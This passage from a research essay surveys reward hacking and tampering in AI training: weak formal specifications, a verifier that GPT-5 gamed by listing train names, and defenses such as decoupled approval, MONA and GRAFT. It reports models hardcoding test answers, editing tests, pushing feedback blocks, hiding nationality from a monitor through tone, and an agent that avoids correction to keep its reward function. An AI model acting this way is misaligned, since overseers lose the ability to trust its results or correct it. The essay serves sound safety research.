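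Swapping "some" and "every" gives the statement that for every y, there is some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y itself. Lean would accept a proof of either version, so a successful proof doesn't show that the translation was right. Another faulty version omits the condition that the set isn't empty. It is false because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum, so a correct checker never accepts a proof of it. Translation errors that make a problem impossible may therefore be noticed, while errors that make it easier can be mistaken for success.

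*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such errors in a standard benchmark for theorem provers. Some formal statements added helpful assumptions or covered only non-negative numbers where the original problem covered all real numbers. A model that proved the easier version still got full credit.

Some systems check a written argument by translating each step into Lean. A wrong translation can hide the error it was meant to expose, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls silent correction. In one example, a step about a real number x with 3ˣ = 5 contained a mistake, and the translating model changed x to a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the Lean version of the faulty step was true.

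*LeanSide* (2026) reports how often a system of this kind misrepresented steps in students' proofs. Experts judged that it had done so for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 cases, the student's small mistake prevented the Lean version from compiling, for instance because two matrices had incompatible dimensions. The software revised the translation until it compiled, which removed the mistake, although its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning even where the student was wrong.

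This difference matters for a grader because its main job is to reject wrong answers. A translator that is 98% accurate on correct work may do much worse on the answers an agent submits when it can't solve the problem. Checking statements one by one doesn't fully solve this, because a formal statement can look right on its own and still misstate a definition from the surrounding text (*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, 2026).

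### A verifier that accepted lists of trains

In the examples so far, weak specifications mostly came from mistakes. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when models learn from an exact but incomplete check. The tasks describe trains, some going east and some west, and the model has to write a logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

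The verifier computed which trains the answer sent east and compared the result with the correct labels. It didn't check whether the answer was a general rule, although the instructions explicitly asked for one that captured the pattern in the trains' attributes. A model could therefore pass by listing the eastbound trains ("train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east"). GPT-5 sometimes disguised the list as a rule whose conditions named individual cars.

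To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car but left the colours and other attributes unchanged. A general rule still works after the renaming, but a list of old names fails. They found no such shortcuts in GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not trained with rewards from automatic verifiers. GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with such rewards, produced them regularly. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

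These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison alone doesn't show that training caused the behaviour. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with different verifiers. The copy trained with the original verifier increasingly earned reward for answers that failed after renaming. When the verifier renamed everything before checking, the gap between pass rates with and without renaming stayed close to zero. The experiment used only one kind of puzzle, but it shows that training with a logically exact verifier can lead a model to avoid the intended task.

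The renaming check doesn't require knowing the right rule, so it applies to any puzzle in which names carry no meaning. Passing the check doesn't guarantee that a rule is useful, though. An answer could describe each eastbound train by all its attributes instead of its name. It would pass as long as no westbound train had the same attributes, but it would probably fail on new trains.

### Testing a specification

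Designers can test a specification before any agent tries to satisfy it. One wrong answer is enough to show that the first sorting specification is too weak. For the input 2, 1, an empty output should fail, but it passes.

Agarwal and colleagues did this systematically with 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Models had to write specifications for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Such specifications normally exist only as logic, so the researchers converted them into programs that accept or reject particular cases. They then tested these programs on valid and invalid inputs and on right and wrong outputs. Some cases came from contestants who had found inputs that broke other people's solutions.

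The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that handled every case correctly for 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models managed 51.1% to 57.8%, and open models 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed to specify problems they could write correct programs for. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the test cases exposed. The test cases surely missed some failures too, because the measured success rates kept falling as Agarwal and colleagues added more tests.

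Tests can also help repair a specification. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), a study of 110 Dafny programs, four specifications accepted invalid inputs or required too much of the output. The study added tests that should fail and told the model whenever one passed. Claude Opus 4.5 then corrected all four. For graders in general, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends a similar automated search for flaws before training.

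These tests still require somebody to know which outputs are wrong. But test results are more likely to hold for untested cases when the tests check a specification than when they check an agent's program. An agent in training learns to satisfy whatever the tests measure, while a specification's author normally has no reason to do only the minimum that passes. This advantage disappears if the same agent writes the specification and is rewarded based on those tests.

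### What kind of task it is

Formal specification works best where the formal statement is the goal. A mathematician who wants to know whether a precisely stated conjecture is true can give it to an untrusted agent and rely on the checker. Even then, getting the statement right may take several attempts. AI systems periodically attempt the statements in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems in Lean, and the results can lead to revisions. Attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems led to its original wording being corrected. The purpose also matters. If an agent copies a published proof, the mathematician still gets a valid answer, but a benchmark meant to measure the agent's ability has failed.

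For most software, a formal specification covers only part of the goal. It can guarantee that a payment program never creates or loses money, but not that customers understand its error messages. The guarantee holds for every input and against every agent, but its value depends on how much of the intended task the specification covers. Designers need other graders for the rest.

Writing the task as a formal specification moves the gap from the grader into the specification, which can be a large improvement. The complete sorting specification has two requirements, which a person can read and test once, while the programs that satisfy it could be thousands of lines long and differ in every run. Rust's unsafe blocks help reviewers in a similar way by concentrating the risk in a small part of the code. The benefit shrinks as specifications grow, and a specification as complicated as the program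 would be about as hard to get right. The agent can also exploit any overlooked flaw in the specification in every run.

Many other tasks have no formal specification. A designer who wants a fair summary of a report can formalise a length limit and require every quotation to appear in the original, but an agent could meet both conditions by copying the first paragraph. Defining fairness precisely enough for a proof checker would mean writing a procedure that separates fair summaries from unfair ones, and that procedure would be another proxy reward.

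## Can the training objective carry the guarantee instead of the environment?

A designer who can't specify a task completely, or can't reliably isolate the grader from the agent, might instead change what training rewards. The agent could still edit the test file, but it would gain nothing by doing so. This is attractive because the guarantee wouldn't depend on the agent being unable to escape its sandbox.

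### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent can get undeserved reward. An agent tampers if it interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by rewriting the reward function. It games the reward if it leaves that process alone and exploits a reward function that rewards the wrong things. In the sorting task, editing the test file is tampering and using the lookup table is gaming.

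This division resembles the one between structural and semantic exploits, but it classifies leaks differently. An agent that copies hidden answers crosses an access boundary, so the exploit is structural. It isn't tampering, because the grader still works as before. Most of the reward-hacking repairs that Zarov and colleagues recorded were for leaks, and a perfect remedy for tampering would have fixed none of those leaks.

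### Tracing the paths to a reward

Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what in a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises and circles for everything else. Arrows run from causes to effects. The sorting task has two paths:

agent's edits → sorting program → score

agent's edits → test file → score

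An agent can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a reward. The test file is on such a path, so editing it may increase the reward. If the designer could remove the arrow from the test file to the score, editing the file would no longer increase the reward for any agent, however capable.

The diagrams can rule out an incentive, but a path in one shows only that an incentive is possible. For example, if every submission already gets full marks, nobody gains by editing the tests, even if the diagram contains a path.

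### Judging the future by the present reward function

In a small grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step it receives +1 for every diamond there and −1 for every rock. It can also step on a tile that changes the −1 to +1. Suppose one diamond and three rocks are within reach. Delivering only the diamond earns 1 per step, while stepping on the tile and delivering everything earns 4.

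Current-reward-function optimisation changes how the agent evaluates its plans. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t and Θₜ for the reward function in force then. At time k, an ordinary agent maximises the expected sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

over future times t. The modified agent maximises the sum of

R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

which applies the present function to every future state. It values a goal area with one diamond and three rocks at 1 − 3 = −2 per step, whatever the function says by then. It can't gain by changing Θₖ either, since its next action comes too late to affect the present.

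There are two versions of this agent. One considers that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has at that time, so it has a reason to protect its present function, even from people who want to correct it. If the function wrongly rewards rocks and visiting the user would fix it, this agent avoids the user and collects rocks. The other version plans as if its present function will guide all its later actions. It has no reason to prevent or cause a correction, and in the same example it ends up collecting diamonds.

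Everitt and colleagues show that the agent in the second version has no incentive to influence its reward function if two assumptions hold. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and the value it assigns to a state of the world must not depend on which reward function is in force. The first assumption fails if, for example, other agents can read the function, since changing it might persuade them to cooperate. The first version also needs the assumption that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. The agent's only incentive regarding the function is then to preserve it.

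*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post about this work by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, reports a test in a similar grid world. The ordinary agent quickly learned to tamper. The modified agent didn't, and it was much better at gathering diamonds even though it collected less reward.

The argument covers changes to the reward function but not to the information it receives. For example, a self-driving car might discover a fault that makes its GPS falsely report that it has arrived. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about its location, which helps only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly.

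An agent that judges every future by the current 20 tests can still game them, because a lookup table passes all 20. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their methods leave open how to specify a good reward.

Their agents also plan by predicting outcomes and evaluating them with a stored function, whereas a language model in reinforcement learning acts first and the grader then scores the result. The nearest equivalent is to score each run with a copy of the reward function saved beforehand, such as a clean test file. Editing the original then earns no reward, but the copy has to stay out of the agent's reach, so the guarantee again depends on a protected environment.

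### Taking one action and asking about another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) assumes that the agent can interfere with all its feedback. A supervisor rates how good an action would be, including its later consequences. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor to rate the second, and training uses only that rating.

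Suppose an agent chooses equally often between honest work, which deserves a rating of 1, and tampering, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the agent always asks for a rating of the action it just took, honest work gets 1 and tampering gets 10. If it instead picks the action to ask about independently of the action it takes, half of the ratings for each action arrive after tampering, which adds 5 to each average. Honest work then averages 6 and tampering 5, so training favours honest work.

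The general proof is short. Let k be the action in question, δ(k) its deserved rating and c the distortion caused by the action taken. The average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k)].

The last factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1. This leaves the update that undistorted ratings would have given.

This requires tampering to shift all ratings by the same amount. If tampering raises only the ratings of questions about tampering, the protection can fail. In the example, let p be the probability that the agent tampers. Questions about tampering then get an average rating of 10p and questions about honest work get 1, so training reinforces tampering once p exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect their guarantee can still hold in such cases while tampering is rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

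The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks stores the feedback, so the agent can falsify it by pushing a block.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ratings of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
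| Ratings of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that the remaining 6% is mostly accidental. Most of the improvement came from switching to ratings and optimising one step at a time, and the independent draw reduced tampering further. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector missed.

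The ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. A human supervisor would be less accurate and would have to judge actions whose results nobody sees. If the supervisor mistakes a lookup table for a good solution, decoupled approval reinforces the lookup table.

### MONA and plans that span several steps

An agent can also prepare an exploit in one step and collect the reward in another. In the sorting task, it might write its own tests using only lists that are already in order, then submit a function that returns its input unchanged. Each test is correct, and the function passes them all.

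Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps that achieve the result only in combination. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At step i, ordinary training credits an action with

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

so the first step of a plan benefits from rewards that arrive later. MONA credits it with

rᵢ + Aᵢ,

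where Aᵢ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer expects to help.

Suppose an agent writes tests and then code to pass them. Easy and varied tests both earn 1 for being correct, but the code then scores 1 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the varied ones. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two rewards, so it favours easy tests, 2 to 1.6. MONA counts only the first reward when training the choice of tests. That reward is 1 either way, so MONA favours neither. It will favour varied tests only if the overseer gives credit for variety.

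Farquhar and colleagues prove a corresponding result with causal influence diagrams. A MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, while an ordinary agent can have one. The MONA agent may still have an incentive to mislead the overseer about the action it is taking.

### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. Over ten training runs per method, ordinary training led to overly simple tests and code that passed them but did badly on better, hidden tests. Solutions from models trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on the hidden tests. Models tried the exploit under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

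The second experiment used simulated loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. Nationality always predicted the correct decision, while whether the applicant's cash flow was positive or negative predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but for an English teacher with the same income and expenses it stressed how little money was left. Its decisions became more accurate than the permitted information could explain, and the monitor detected almost nothing. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The same change had no effect on the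 MONA model, which did about as well as is possible without knowing nationality.

The penalty probably didn't cause this secrecy. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still didn't mention it. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

The third experiment used a grid world where a camera ends the episode once it sees a box fall into a hole. Each box adds 1 point and each step subtracts 0.01, so a second box raises the score if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that optimised over enough steps blocked the camera with one box and pushed both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in only one, as intended. But when the overseer's judgements were noisy, an agent needed to optimise over more than one step to perform well.

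### What MONA leaves possible

MONA doesn't prevent an exploit that fits within one step. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model that hardcodes the expected test outputs when it writes its solution, which is the same exploit as the lookup table.

The designer decides what counts as a step. If a whole programming session is one step, MONA does not protect against anything the agent does during it. Shorter steps split up more of the possible plans but require more judgements, and Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest step that an overseer can evaluate accurately. That size depends on the task, so the designer has to choose it again for each kind of work.

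The overseer's judgement also mustn't depend on what happens next. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and that decision determined the approval given to the rewritten application. The model being trained learned to influence the copy through tone, and the exploit returned. Approval therefore can't be automated by using observed results, even though they are often the easiest way to tell that a step was useful.

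The restriction also prevents agents from learning good strategies that overseers don't understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. MONA would probably not have reinforced it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak for the protection to justify the restriction.

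### From an incentive to a trained model

These results describe what an objective rewards, but a trained language model may behave in ways that its latest objective never rewarded, because earlier text, earlier training and a limited number of runs have also shaped it. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee that the model won't carry out a multi-step exploit. They cite Richard Ngo, who in 2020 questioned the value of myopic training because a model might learn to pursue its own goals within a run. Uesato and colleagues likewise leave open whether an agent that never tampered in training might do so elsewhere.

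A training objective fails one of the six conditions for eliminating a class, that the property hold even for hostile code, because it can't stop anything during a run. A bounds check in a memory-safe language meets that condition because it stops a bad access regardless of why the program attempted it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an evaluation, where file permissions and network rules still apply but a training objective doesn't.

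There is also direct evidence that exploits can spread beyond the conditions that rewarded them. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained a model on an arithmetic game in which it could cheat by altering a test. They then gave it programming problems with visible tests. It cheated on 39.6% of them, up from 11.5% before this training, mostly by hardcoding answers, which hadn't been possible in the arithmetic game. But the effect depended on the format, since the rate hardly changed in four of five versions with less familiar instructions.

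### Confining exploits to removable parts

The same paper presents GRAFT, a method that lets the model learn to cheat but tries to confine the cheating to neurons that can be removed. Ward and colleagues add two groups of new neurons to a model, one to keep and one to discard. Runs that a monitor flags for cheating update only the discard group, while other runs update both. After training, the developers delete the discard group. The monitor doesn't affect the reward on these runs, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding its exploits.

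In the arithmetic game, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It returned an expression and a test. The monitor caught tests that accepted everything but missed tests that only dropped the use-once rule. When Ward and colleagues penalised flagged runs, the model stopped writing the first kind of test and wrote the second kind in about 26% of runs. With GRAFT, it cheated in up to 38% of runs before they deleted the discard group and in 1.6% afterwards, compared with 4.7% for the starting model.

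The method failed on one version of a sorting task. Cheating earned nothing on prompts where the list began with its largest number, and nothing else distinguished those prompts. The model never learned to recognise them and tried to cheat on every prompt. Honest sorting no longer occurred in any run, so training could not reinforce it. Penalising the detected exploits worked slightly better here, because it made honest sorting worthwhile on more prompts.

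Deleted neurons can't produce an exploit, but no theorem guarantees that they contained all the cheating. Exploits that the monitor misses also update the remaining neurons. Ward and colleagues offer several explanations for why this often does little harm. One is that once a model earns full reward from detectable exploits, training barely pushes it toward others, but that depends on which exploit the model finds first. Ward and colleagues chose environments in which penalties were known to backfire, so their results don't show how often GRAFT would be the better choice in ordinary training.

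### Impossible tasks and uncertain rewards

Some incentives to cheat come from tasks that nobody can complete honestly. Agents in *EvilGenie*, for example, hardcoded answers far more often when the tests were faulty. An appeal channel would let the agent report that a file is missing or that a test contradicts the instructions, and a separate judge would check the claim, which is often easy.

To discourage false alarms, the agent could state a probability p that its appeal will succeed and receive

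1 − (p − x)²,

where x is 1 if the judge upholds the appeal and 0 otherwise. An agent that is right 70% of the time gets 0.79 on average if it states 0.7, but only 0.70 if it claims certainty. However, suppose 10% of tasks are impossible. An agent that appeals every task and always states 0.1 earns 0.91 on average without doing any work. The designer must therefore keep this score separate from the reward for the task, and a rejected appeal has to send the agent back to work. Even then, an exploit that reliably earns full marks remains at least as profitable as an honest appeal. The channel helps most where cheating is difficult or risky.

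Another approach is to make the agent uncertain about what the designer wants. Suppose a sorting function passes 19 of 20 tests and a lookup table passes all 20. If the agent believes there is a 10% chance that the designer wants a program that sorts any list, in which case the table is worth nothing, the table's expected value is 0.9 × 20 = 18. The sorting function is worth 19 either way, so the agent prefers it, as it would at any probability above 5%.

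Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that treat the intended reward as unknown and learn about it from the user. In the grid world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's correction is trustworthy. Under assumptions like those above, its only reason to influence the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This could still cause harm, for example if the agent forcefully interrogates the user. The designer also has to specify how feedback relates to the intended reward. If that specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction.

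An agent that can't ask questions gets less from this approach. If its uncertainty stays fixed, maximising the average of several possible rewards is the same as maximising one new proxy reward, and the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies to that proxy too. In the sorting example, the average may be a much better proxy than the 20 tests, but only if somebody included the possibility that the designer wanted a program that sorts any list.
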